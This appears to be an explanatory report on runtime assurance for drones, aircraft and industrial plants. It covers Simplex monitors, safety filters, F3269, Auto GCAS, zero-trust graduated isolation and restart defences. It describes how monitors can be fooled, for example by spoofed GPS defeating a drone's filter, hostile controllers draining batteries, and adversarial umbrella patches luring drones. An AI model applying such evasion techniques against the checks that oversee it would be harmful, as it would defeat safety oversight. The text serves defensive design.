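The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" explains the reasoning with the example of sorting a list. Fast sorting programs can be complicated and hard to verify. Bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbouring items until none is out of place, is slow but easy to verify. A computer can run an unverified fast program first, check the result, and use bubble sort if anything is out of order. The list always ends up sorted, as long as the fast program can only move items, not change them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combined system as having the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

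On the drone, the mission computer with its learned vision model is the complex controller. The backup controller is a short program on the flight controller that can brake, hover and fly home. The monitor, also on the flight controller, applies a switching rule to select which of the two is in charge. The builder has to verify the monitor, the rule and the backup, but not the vision model.

A drone can't undo a collision the way a computer can redo a sort, so the monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent the collision.

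### States the backup can recover from

A machine's state includes its position, speed and remaining battery charge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states. If the backup controller takes over in any of these states, it can keep the machine within the recoverable set from then on.

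Suppose the drone is flying straight at the mast, faster than on a normal survey. Let *d* be its distance from the mast, *v* its speed and *a* the hardest braking it can manage. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

and it can recover only if *h* is at least zero. At d = 30 metres, v = 20 metres per second and a = 6 metres per second squared,

h = 30 − 400/12 ≈ −3.3 metres

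The drone hasn't touched anything yet, so its state is admissible. But the state is no longer recoverable, because even with full braking the drone would hit the mast at about 6 metres per second.

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the margin runs out, because switching takes time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a monitor that predicts whether the backup would still succeed if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more control interval. If so, the complex controller may continue. In another common method, the monitor shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one interval, and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

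If the controller is hostile, the prediction must be based on the worst command it could send. Suppose 0.2 seconds can pass before the drone starts to brake, and the mission computer accelerates the drone at 3 metres per second squared during that time. The drone covers about 4 metres, reaches 20.6 metres per second and then needs another 35 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at about 39 metres from the mast instead of 33.

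The recoverable set also covers the battery, which an attacker could drain by flying the drone back and forth. If home is at one corner of the 300 by 400 metre area, the furthest corner is 500 metres away, or 50 seconds at 10 metres per second. A monitor that allowed another minute for landing and reserve would send the drone home from there with 110 seconds of flight left. The attacker would still ruin the survey, but the drone would land where it should. (The route home has to avoid the mast too.)

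### Safety filters and a false distance

A Simplex switch replaces the complex controller's command entirely. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary, often by using a control barrier function, which is a margin *h* that stays at or above zero while the machine is safe. The filter accepts a command *u* in state *x* only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. The designer chooses α, a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink. If α is 2 per second and the margin is 10 metres, the margin may shrink by up to 20 metres per second. When the margin is zero, it may not shrink at all. If the requested command breaks the rule, the filter uses the closest command that satisfies it.

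For the drone, *u* is its acceleration towards the mast, with braking as a negative number. The margin changes at −v(1 + u/a), so the rule becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 2 per second and the same speed and braking as before, and ignoring delays, the filter behaves like this:

| Distance the filter receives | Margin h | Highest acceleration it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +26.7 m | +10 m/s² (in effect, no limit) |
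| 45 m | +11.7 m | +1 m/s² |
| 40 m | +6.7 m | −2 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |
| 30 m | −3.3 m | −8 m/s² (more than the drone can manage) |

The drone has no sensor that measures distance to obstacles, so the flight controller calculates it from the GPS position and a stored map. Suppose a compromised receiver reports a position 15 metres too far from the mast. The real distance is 30 metres and the margin is −3.3, but the filter receives 45 metres, calculates a margin of about +11.7, and lets the drone continue and even accelerate a little. If the error stays at 15 metres and the mission computer keeps commanding the drone forward, the drone hits the mast at about 13 metres per second, with more than four times the energy it would have had if it had braked immediately.

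The filter's mathematics is correct throughout, so more proofs about it wouldn't help. The monitor needs information that an attacker who falsifies the controller's data can't also falsify. On the drone, this could come from a small radar wired directly to the flight controller and an obstacle map that the mission computer can't edit. The mission computer also must not be able to change the monitor's thresholds or deprive it of processor time. If radar and GPS disagree, the monitor can use the shorter distance, though an attacker who compromised the radar could then stop the drone at will.

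Data can flow from the backup to the main controller with less risk than in the other direction. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the backup sends limited information to the main controller so that the system switches to the backup less often. *Synergistic Simplex* applies a similar idea to perception, where a learned program may fail to detect an obstacle.

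### From Simplex to an aircraft standard

The standards body ASTM turned this approach into requirements for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard applies to any function not developed under accepted aviation rules, including machine-learned software, off-the-shelf car parts and, in some designs, a human pilot.

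F3269 has the same parts as Simplex under different names, plus an input manager that checks data before the monitor or backup uses it. For example, it would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also compares independent measurements with known models of how they should behave. This might expose a crude false GPS position but probably not a slow drift.

The standard distinguishes the threshold that triggers the backup from the limit it protects, beyond which the whole system has failed. The designer has to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. ASTM also recommends, but doesn't require, setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing "chattering", which is rapid switching back and forth. One remedy is to return control only at a larger margin than the one that triggered the switch.

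F3269 also requires designers to calculate coverage:

coverage = (states where the monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (states where a backup can fix it)

If the drone's monitor has a map of the whole survey area but its backup works only in light wind, run-time assurance doesn't cover flights on windy days. The designer must ensure that the aircraft relies on run-time assurance only in conditions it covers.

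The standard is meant to let a maker change the complex function after certification with little new approval work. This is particularly useful for learned software, since the drone's builder could retrain the vision model without starting certification again. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as an excuse for a badly designed controller.

A machine may need several monitors. One monitor on the drone might trigger an immediate return because of the battery while another triggers a stop because of the mast. ASTM requires a program called the arbitrator to choose between these responses. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) instead derives a separate switching rule for each component from contracts that state what the other components guarantee, which avoids analysing the whole machine at once.

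### F-16s that pull themselves up

ASTM's main worked example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014 and has saved lives. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely and the pilot doesn't react to a warning, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-g climb and then returns control, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command.

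*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which makes it, now claims at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground, though AFRL helped develop the system.

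Individual cases are persuasive even without a control group, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would probably have crashed. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one such case, a trainee who blacked out under high g-forces. Other cases are less clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

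This record provides little evidence about attacks. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map, so a false position could mislead it much as it misleads the drone's filter. A failure elsewhere in the aircraft can also disable it. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed in January 2026, former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te pointed out that the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

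### A pilot tries to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a test with a deliberately uncooperative controller. In September 2024 they installed a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and a human pilot tried to push it past limits on altitude, g-force and position. The filter's backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Its margin *h* was the smallest margin that the aircraft would have during the turn, as long as the turn ended safely. The filter then blended the two commands:

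command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

When the margin is large, λ is near zero and the pilot flies normally. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The positive number β sets how late the filter intervenes.

The researchers ran 14 tests over five flights and report success in all of them. In one, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The measured g-force went beyond its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

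Fourteen tests is a small sample, and the guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. Singletary also runs a company that sells such safety technology. But the pilot repeatedly tried to cause trouble, which makes the tests better evidence about hostile commands than ordinary flights would be. An earlier version of the filter stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h before it could cross a geofence, which is closer to the survey drone's situation.

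Singletary and colleagues intend the filter for AI pilots too, but a human gave the commands in all the F-16 tests. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, and the run-time checks prevented every collision. Because the aircraft were simulated, the checks didn't have to cope with faulty sensors or unexpected gusts.

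### When the controller is malicious

The switching rule depends only on the commands and the machine's state, so it works the same way for a bug and for an attacker. But the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and malware takes over its operating system, the malware can disable the backup too. The survey drone avoids this by keeping its monitor and backup on the flight controller. The cheaper drone has only one processor, so it depends on its kernel to isolate them from the complex controller.

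*S3A* (2012) describes Secure System Simplex, a version of Simplex for controllers that malware may have infected. It checks whether the machine is approaching a physical limit, and also monitors the computer for signs of infection, such as a change in how long the control program takes to run. If the program normally takes 0.4 milliseconds and suddenly takes 0.5, something may have added code to it. The backup can then take over while the machine is still far from danger. This check could miss malware that leaves the run time unchanged, but the physical switching rule would still apply.

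An attacker who can't override the limits may still exploit them. Hijacked software could repeatedly steer the drone towards the mast, making it brake and hover until its battery monitor sent it home. If the backup landed the drone immediately instead, the attacker could choose the landing place by timing the misbehaviour. A designer should therefore assess every place where the backup might leave the drone, and might require a person to approve returning control to the mission computer.

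### Valves, clutches and small motors

An attacker who takes over the flight controller could switch off all of these monitors, but some physical limits would still hold. The simplest example is a relief valve on a pressure vessel. A spring holds a disc shut, and the valve opens when

P · A > F

where *P* is the pressure above atmospheric, *A* the area of the disc and *F* the force of the spring. A disc of 10 square centimetres and a spring force of 1,000 newtons give an opening pressure of 10 bar, whatever the plant's computers command. Nobody can change that over a network. But engineers choose the valve's size for the accidents they expect, and a reaction that produces gas faster than the valve can release it may still burst the vessel.

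A robot arm can have a clutch that slips above a certain torque. If it slips at 30 newton-metres and the hand is half a metre from the joint, the hand can't push steadily with more than 60 newtons, though a fast-moving arm could strike harder. A torque limit stored as a number in the motor's controller is cheaper but weaker, because an attacker with permission to change settings can raise it. Software collision detection has a similar weakness, and an intruder could reportedly switch it off on the Unitree G1.

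A geofence is enforced by software, though it can look like a physical limit. It depends on an accurate position reading, and in DARPA's HACMS tests one aircraft left its geofence even though engineers had rebuilt its software. A tether would hold a small drone more reliably but would make a survey of this size impractical. The builder could instead choose motors that can't push the drone beyond 10 metres per second in still air. At that speed it needs about 8 metres to stop instead of 33, and hits anything in its way with a quarter of the energy, but it also flies home more slowly in an emergency.

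### Overcautious monitors

Operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. A manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early ground-collision systems warned F-16 pilots so early that some ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour didn't improve. The Air Force therefore gave its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a recovery that injures the pilot or makes the aircraft uncontrollable defeats its purpose. Research sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also calls for limits on unsafe behaviour and nuisance activations in small civil aircraft.

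Part of the caution comes from limited computing power. A small computer can store a fixed recoverable set and check it quickly, but the set has to allow for the worst conditions. If the builder assumes braking of only 4 metres per second squared because of possible wind, the drone must start braking at 50 metres instead of 33, even on calm days. Recalculating the set in flight would avoid the unneeded margin but takes more processing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off as unresolved in current methods, and adds that blended commands like those on the VISTA are hard to certify formally.

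### Does the backup need a proof?

Proving that a backup works from every state in the recoverable set is difficult for any backup more complicated than braking. Designers disagree about whether this proof is necessary, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Some want heavy verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Others accept an unverified backup if the computer checks the backup's plan during operation.

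Black-Box Simplex belongs to the latter approach. Roughly, the system accepts a command only if it can verify a complete plan for reaching safety from the state the command would produce, and it saves that plan. If the next check fails, the machine follows the saved plan. Even a neural network can propose the plans, because a bad plan fails the check. The builder still has to trust the checking program and its model of the machine, and the processor has to finish each check in time. For the survey drone, whose backup mostly brakes and hovers, a conventional proof is probably easier.

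### Harms outside the model

A monitor protects only against dangers its designers thought to measure. In some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while staying within its limits on altitude, g-force and position. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle to the airflow. The survey drone's monitor might keep it clear of the mast but let it hit a cable that isn't on the map. It also wouldn't stop hijacked software from photographing the neighbours or falsifying the survey. Engineers who later used false measurements to build a wall could cause more damage than a crashed drone.

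Adding rules for every such harm would make the monitor larger, which works against the reason for having one. The builder can reasonably limit it to collisions, boundaries and battery, and deal with false measurements in other ways, such as comparing some survey points with ground measurements.

### When there is no safe state

Simplex guarantees safety only if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the model stays accurate. Suppose a crane swings into the drone's path 20 metres ahead while it flies at 20 metres per second. The margin drops to about −13 metres at once, and no switching rule can help. The builder can only reduce the risk in advance, by limiting speed to what the drone's sensors allow. If its radar reliably detects obstacles at 30 metres, the drone can stop in time only from speeds up to

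√(2 · 6 · 30) ≈ 19 metres per second

or less once delays count.

Some machines cannot always stop safely. A drone can hover for a few minutes, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash behind it. F3269 requires a monitor with several backups to choose among them by priority, and suggests the one with the lowest-risk outcome. For the drone, that could mean landing in an empty field instead of trying to reach home with too little charge. The builder has to mark such fields on the map before take-off, because a simple monitor cannot detect from the air whether people are standing in one.

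## When is cutting off a suspected component itself dangerous?

Cutting off a suspected component can be dangerous if a machine needs it, whereas refusing a suspicious request in an office is the cautious choice. Suppose the survey drone correctly detects that counterfeit satellite signals have shifted its GPS position by 60 metres, and it stops using GPS. It now has only its inertial sensors, and with the accelerometer error assumed earlier, their drift reaches 60 metres after about 49 seconds. After that, the drone's position estimate is worse than the false GPS position would have been, assuming the attacker leaves the shift at 60 metres. If the alarm was false, the drone has given up an accurate GPS position without any security benefit.

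Ignoring GPS still makes sense if the drone can land before the drift matters much. It can do so from a height of 20 metres by descending at 2 metres per second, which takes 10 seconds.

### A robot, a car and a drone

A machine can respond to a failed check in three ways. Failing closed means refusing everything the check protected. Failing safe means moving to the least harmful state it can reach. Degraded operation means it keeps running with fewer functions.

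| | Parked wheeled robot | Car on a motorway | Drone in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Stays where it is | Ignores steering and brake commands | Stops its motors and falls |
| Fail safe | Stays where it is | Pulls onto the hard shoulder | Lands in a field marked beforehand |
| Degraded operation | Rarely worth the risk | Drives slowly to the next exit | Flies home without the mission computer |

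Office security rules work well for a parked robot, because failing closed is also failing safe. A humanoid robot is harder, because it may need its motors to stay upright. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, and it needs steering, brakes and some view of the road to reach the shoulder. A rule that cuts off all suspected components could remove one of these when the car needs it. The right response can also change within minutes, since a drone is as easy to shut down as the parked robot only until it takes off.

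### One false alarm in a million

If a machine checks a component once a second, and one check in a million wrongly fails, the machine will wrongly cut off the component about once every 12 days of operation. A 20-minute drone flight includes 1,200 checks, so about one flight in 830 would have a wrongful cutoff. A company with 100 drones that each fly ten times a day would have more than one wrongful cutoff a day.

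Real attacks are probably much rarer. If one flight in 100,000 is attacked and the check detects every attack, there are still 120 false alarms for each real one. Stopping the motors at every alarm would destroy 120 sound drones for each hijacked one.

The builder could wait for three failures in a row before cutting off the component. If false alarms were independent, this would practically eliminate wrongful cutoffs. But radio interference can last several seconds. If one false alarm in ten comes from a disturbance that long, wrongful cutoffs become only ten times rarer, about one every four months. Waiting also gives a real attacker two more seconds, in which the drone flies 20 metres.

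It usually helps more to make the response less harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the component is compromised, *H* the harm that cutting it off would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the cutoff itself causes. Cutting it off is worthwhile only if

p · H > C

After one alarm in the example above, *p* is 1 in 121, or about 0.8%. Suppose a crash costs $50,000 and a repeated survey costs $200. Ignoring the mission computer's waypoints prevents an expected $413 of harm for $200, so it is worthwhile even though more than 99% of the alarms are false. Stopping the motors causes a crash every time, so it can be worthwhile only if the attacker would do something worse than crash the drone.

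Several alerts justify a stronger response than one. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience*, define a component's trust score as the probability that it isn't hostile, and update it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Lotto and colleagues assume that alerts catch 90% of compromised components and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, so each alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 18. If the initial probability of compromise is 1%, one alert raises it to 15%, two to 77% and three to 98%.

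This calculation also assumes that the alerts are independent, but three alerts from the same faulty detector provide little more evidence than one. Ge and Zhu warn that scores based on past behaviour are especially prone to error, and that constant checking at maximum security can slow the system down.

### Withdrawing one power at a time

In a graduated response, the machine withdraws some of a suspected component's powers instead of disconnecting it entirely. Lotto and colleagues published the most detailed version for physical systems in September 2026 and call it Safety-Aware Zero Trust. It can restrict a component's three powers (observation, influence and command) separately. There are five modes:

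| Mode | What the component keeps | Possible use on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All its normal powers | Normal survey |
| Guarded | Limited commands; its data counts for less or needs extra checks | The mission computer may request only nearby waypoints |
| Observation-only | Visible data, with little or no automatic influence and no remote commands | The operator sees the GPS position, but the flight controller ignores it |
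| Safe-local | Local safety functions set in advance | The flight controller flies home by itself |
| Isolated | At most a protected channel for health checks and recovery | The mission computer can only prove which software it is running |

The modes don't form a simple scale from dangerous to safe. Observation-only is mild for the camera but serious for the only GPS receiver.

The design adds two parts to the NIST architecture. A Telemetry Broker is an enforcement point for measurements, and it decides who may see them and which programs may use them. A Safety Engine works with the policy engine to choose the modes. It first excludes any combination that would break a hard limit, such as leaving the controller without enough measurements. It then picks the remaining combination with the lowest score:

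score = λ₁ · attack risk left + λ₂ · lost performance + λ₃ · physical harm from the restriction + λ₄ · cost of switching

The owner sets the weights λ. The third term counts only the predicted harm that each candidate adds relative to a fixed reference response. A candidate that breaks a hard limit is unacceptable, whatever its score. If no combination is acceptable, the system uses a fallback that the owner chose in advance. Restoring a component's powers takes a new decision, which may require fresh attestation and a minimum waiting time, so that the component doesn't start issuing commands again as soon as an alarm stops.

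### What happened in a simulated power grid

Lotto and colleagues tested the design on a standard model grid with 30 buses (connection points), six generators and 55 measurements. A control centre estimates the grid's state from these measurements. The simulated attacker starts with five compromised measurement points, spreads to others, and alters readings together so they still look consistent. An attack counts as harmful if it passes the check for bad data and keeps at least 5% of its intended effect.

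The first test covered only the measurements, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 steps each:

| | No restrictions | Full isolation | Graduated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised measurement points | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that were harmful | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Measurements that operators could still see | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Estimation-quality score (lower is better) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

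Compared with doing nothing, graduated limits reduced harmful attacks by 91.3% and full isolation reduced them by 92.9%. Isolation also gave slightly better estimates, while graduated limits gained only half a percentage point of visibility. On these figures, isolation looks like the better choice for this grid, which can spare some readings because it has 55 measurements and only 29 unknowns. A drone with one GPS receiver can't spare that receiver's readings, so the result might differ there, but nobody has tested it.

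The second test added limits on commands to the generators. A generator in Safe-local mode holds its last approved output and ignores new requests. Over 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of demand, the restrictions led to 15, 18 and 23 cases in which the grid broke a hard limit. The same requests led to none when all the generators were unrestricted. In every case at the highest demand, there was a surplus of power and at least one generator was in Safe-local mode.

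That is direct evidence, though only from a simulation, that a defence can itself cause physical trouble. It doesn't show that the restrictions were a mistake overall. The simulated attacker falsified measurements but never sent the generators false commands, so the test measured the harm the restrictions caused but not the harm they might prevent.

The Safety Engine also failed to predict these cases. Removing the physical harm term from its score didn't change any decisions. It may have missed the cases because it used forecast demand, which differed from actual demand.

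A third test added a prediction of how the grid's frequency would move in the next five seconds. This dynamic term changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. The grid was under less stress afterwards in 40 of those cases, more in 49 and the same in three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time, so the test provides no real evidence that the prediction helped or hurt.

The results on delay are clearer. Lotto and colleagues raised the time before an approved command took effect from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for generators in Guarded mode. The average peak frequency deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042 hertz, and the grid's settling time rose from 0.08 to 0.23 seconds. The commands were identical in both versions, so the delay alone caused these changes. Both deviations are tiny on a 60-hertz grid and far below the model's limit of 1.5 hertz, so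 slower authorization reduced the safety margin without endangering the grid.

When a correction comes late, a partial one can be worse than a full one. When the engine could account for the longer delays, it changed 79 of 8,000 decisions, most often by lifting a partial restriction.

These results all come from one simplified grid and one family of attacks, with weights the researchers chose themselves. The researchers claim only that the trade-offs can be built into a working system and inspected, and the tests support that claim.

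The closest earlier design, in *Cyber-physical zero trust architecture for industrial cyber-physical systems* (Feng and Hu, 2023), gives each component a trust score that reflects how a break-in could spread between computers and the physical process. In simulations, this raised the probability of detecting false-data attacks by more than 31% compared with a weak baseline, a standard zero trust system that had no rules for such attacks.

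According to Lotto and colleagues, the earlier design uses physical information mainly to decide which connections to block, and doesn't account for the harm that blocking them may cause. The 31% and 91.3% figures can't be compared, because one measures detection and the other measures harmful attacks. Lotto and colleagues rebuilt the earlier grid of connections but not the original attack, so there is no direct comparison either.

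### Restarting before the damage is done

A restart takes a component out of service only briefly, and it removes malware that exists only in working memory. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) describes a design that restarts the computer on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack, so it doesn't depend on alarms at all. Each cycle has four steps:

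1. The computer restarts with all its outside connections switched off.
2. In this short protected period, trusted code reads the state of the machine. If necessary, a safety controller steers it back from danger.
3. The trusted code calculates how long the machine could stay recoverable under the worst possible commands, and sets the next restart before that.
4. A separate hardware timer stores the restart time, and the connections open.

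*Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) describes a timer that restarts a system's computer. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle, and only in a protected period, so an attacker who takes over the computer later can't postpone the restart. In the paper's example, a hijacked drone flies towards a forbidden zone, and the timer restarts its computer before the drone gets there.

The design relies on inertia, meaning that the physical state takes time to become dangerous. How much time depends heavily on the machine. Suppose an attacker takes over the survey drone's flight controller at height *h* and stops the motors. After *t* seconds the drone has fallen ½gt². If its motors can lift twice its weight, it needs the same distance again to stop, so it survives only if

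g · t² < h

At 30 metres, *t* must be less than about 1.7 seconds. If the restart takes 0.5 seconds of that, the attacker can have control for at most 1.2 seconds. The flight controller would then have to restart so often that it would be out of action for almost 30% of the flight. This is impractical unless the controller can restart in a few milliseconds.

The mission computer is a much better candidate for regular restarts, because the drone can hover without it. If it takes 30 seconds to restart and does so every five minutes, the restarts take about 90 seconds of a 20-minute flight. A supermarket freezer can tolerate even longer interruptions. Its controller could restart every half hour and cool the food before reconnecting, but an attacker who still had access to the shop's control panel could order another defrost as soon as the controller reconnected.

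The main weakness of restarting is that it doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Malware saved in permanent storage also comes back unless secure boot stops it. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) cites two related designs, YOLO and FIRED, which also reset the computer frequently. FIRED adds diversification, which generally means changing details of the software each time so that the same exploit may not work twice.

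### Recovering within a deadline

A machine with several computers can move work away from a compromised one. In *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) proposed bounded-time recovery, which allows such a machine to produce wrong outputs for no more than a fixed time after a fault appears. An aircraft can tolerate a short malfunction, much as it tolerates turbulence, because its inertia keeps it within its safe range of flight for a while.

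An attacker who controls several computers could misuse them one after another, starting each time the machine has recovered. If damage occurs after D seconds of wrong outputs and the attacker may control up to f computers, the designer should therefore aim for

R = D / f

With D = 1.2 seconds and three such computers, the machine has 0.4 seconds to recover from each.

Before the machine starts, a planning program works out which computer should do which job for each combination of failures. While the machine runs, the computers check each other's work. When one finds a fault, it sends evidence to the others, and they switch to the plan that leaves out the faulty computer. If too little computing power remains for every job, the system drops the less important ones first, as an aircraft would drop in-flight entertainment to keep flight control.

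An attacker could use a compromised computer to accuse a sound one and have the machine cut it off. Chen and colleagues therefore require an accusation to come with evidence that the other computers can verify. A missing message leaves no such evidence, because the sender may have withheld it or the receiver may have falsely reported it missing. For these cases, Chen and colleagues suggest letting either computer report the connection between them as faulty. The machine then stops using that connection but keeps both computers, and treats a computer as suspect only if it is involved in many such reports.

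Bounded-time recovery also needs fewer copies of each program. If f computers are compromised, hiding every wrong output can take 3f + 1 copies, but detecting a wrong output takes only f + 1, because at least one copy is sound and its output will differ. This matters because embedded devices can't easily support defences that need a lot of redundancy, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Resilient Execution with Bounded-Time Recovery (REBOUND)*.

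REBOUND is the university's working version. The project page *BTR for CPS* reports a test on a simulated, slightly modified Volvo XC90 network, with the cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. Under attack, the system misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds before it recovered. In 50 milliseconds, a car at that speed travels about 1.5 metres, and even hard braking would barely change its speed. The result is encouraging for cruise control, but the test covered only one function in a simulation, and a wrong steering command might leave less time to recover.

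*GeoShield* (2025) extends the idea to systems spread over several regions. If it can't restore correct operation in time, it switches to a safe mode. Neither system could protect the survey drone's flight control, because the drone has no second flight controller to take over.

### Deciding who may disconnect what

People make many of the decisions to isolate components in a plant, and CISA advises owners to settle them before an incident. The response plan should define when and where to disconnect systems and name the people who may do so without asking permission. CISA recommends reviewing the plan every quarter and testing it at least once a year.

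CISA gives two examples. If an intruder reaches the safety network, shutting the plant down may be right, because the owner then loses money instead of risking an accident. If the intruder is on an engineering workstation that isn't connected to anything, the plant can probably keep running.

CISA warns that aggressive isolation can cause a safety incident. Security staff should work out with the operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. A water plant might run for days without its office network but only for hours without readings from a distant reservoir. CISA suggests starting with "soft segmentation", a carefully defined dividing point within the network, which may be less disruptive than cutting everything off. It also advises owners to limit what their security software may block automatically, because a block could interfere with a safety-critical process.

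This advice depends on people having time to talk. In the Booz Allen exercise, an AI model was working among the controllers after about 16 minutes, so a plan that starts with a meeting may be too slow. Owners could let software make the mild, reversible cuts immediately and leave shutdowns to the people named in the plan.

### Keeping attackers out of the emergency entrance

Access controls can also lock out the people who need to prevent an accident. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests break-glass accounts, which staff use only when normal access fails. These accounts should expire quickly, and the owner should audit every use. If normal access is too slow, staff may create unofficial shortcuts, which are worse because nobody monitors them.

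But attackers can also use a bypass meant for operators. At the Saudi plant, someone had left the safety controllers' key switch in the programming position. An attacker can also cause a lockout and wait for a hurried engineer to type the emergency password into a compromised computer.

Limiting what the bypass can do is a better protection than expiry and auditing alone, because an audit may find the misuse only after the damage. Anyone within reach can press the emergency stop on a factory robot, and that is acceptable because the button can only stop the robot. The drone's emergency order could likewise allow only a landing in a field marked before take-off. Someone who stole the emergency key could ruin a survey or steal the drone, but couldn't fly it into the mast. Giving each drone its own key would prevent one theft from grounding the fleet.

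Some emergencies require broader privileges, such as permission to reprogram a controller that an attacker has altered. For these, the owner can require physical presence, which CISA says is already a common second factor in plants. Someone on the internet can't reach a switch inside a locked cabinet, and an alarm that sounds until the switch is back in its normal position would make it hard to forget.

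The emergency route also has to work when the normal one has failed. In Minnesota, the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so an emergency account on the same controllers might have been useless. A hand-operated valve would still have worked if someone on the night shift knew how to use it.

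## How can a learned component undermine a trust boundary?

A machine can withdraw powers from a component only if something looks wrong with it. A learned component, such as the survey drone's vision model, can do harm while everything looks normal. Suppose a stranger lays a patterned tarpaulin in a field to lure the drone there, and the model mistakes it for a feature to survey. The mission computer then requests a waypoint above the tarpaulin, and the drone flies to it. The request passes every check because the computer's attestation report matches the approved software, the authentication code is valid, the waypoint lies inside the survey area, and the path avoids the mast.

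The partition still prevents the vision model from commanding the motors. But the attacker needs only the two permitted channels that the survey requires, which bring images in through the camera and send waypoints out to the flight controller.

### Patterns that a camera misreads

Training adjusts a model's weights, often millions of numbers, until it gives the right answers on its example images. Nothing makes the model rely on the same features that a person would. An attacker with a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can therefore search for a pattern that pushes it towards a wrong answer. If *V* is the camera image and *m* is 1 where a printed patch covers the view and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

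V · (1 − m) + δ · m

and the attacker chooses δ, the patch.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person. In such a drone, a learned tracker draws a box around the person in each image, and a conventional controller flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means that the person is moving away, so the controller brings the drone closer. If the box shrinks to a fraction *s* of its proper height, the drone settles at

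d = s · d₀

where *d₀* is the distance it was meant to keep. A box of half the proper height brings a drone from 12 metres to 6.

The researchers flew three commercial models ten times each, without access to their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
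| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

A net gun can reach a drone nine metres away, and the researchers used one to catch the DJI Mini 4 Pro. Six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The paper also reports success rates of 100% against a drone whose tracking model the researchers knew, but those results deserve less weight because an operator carried that drone by hand and some of the runs began within net-gun range.

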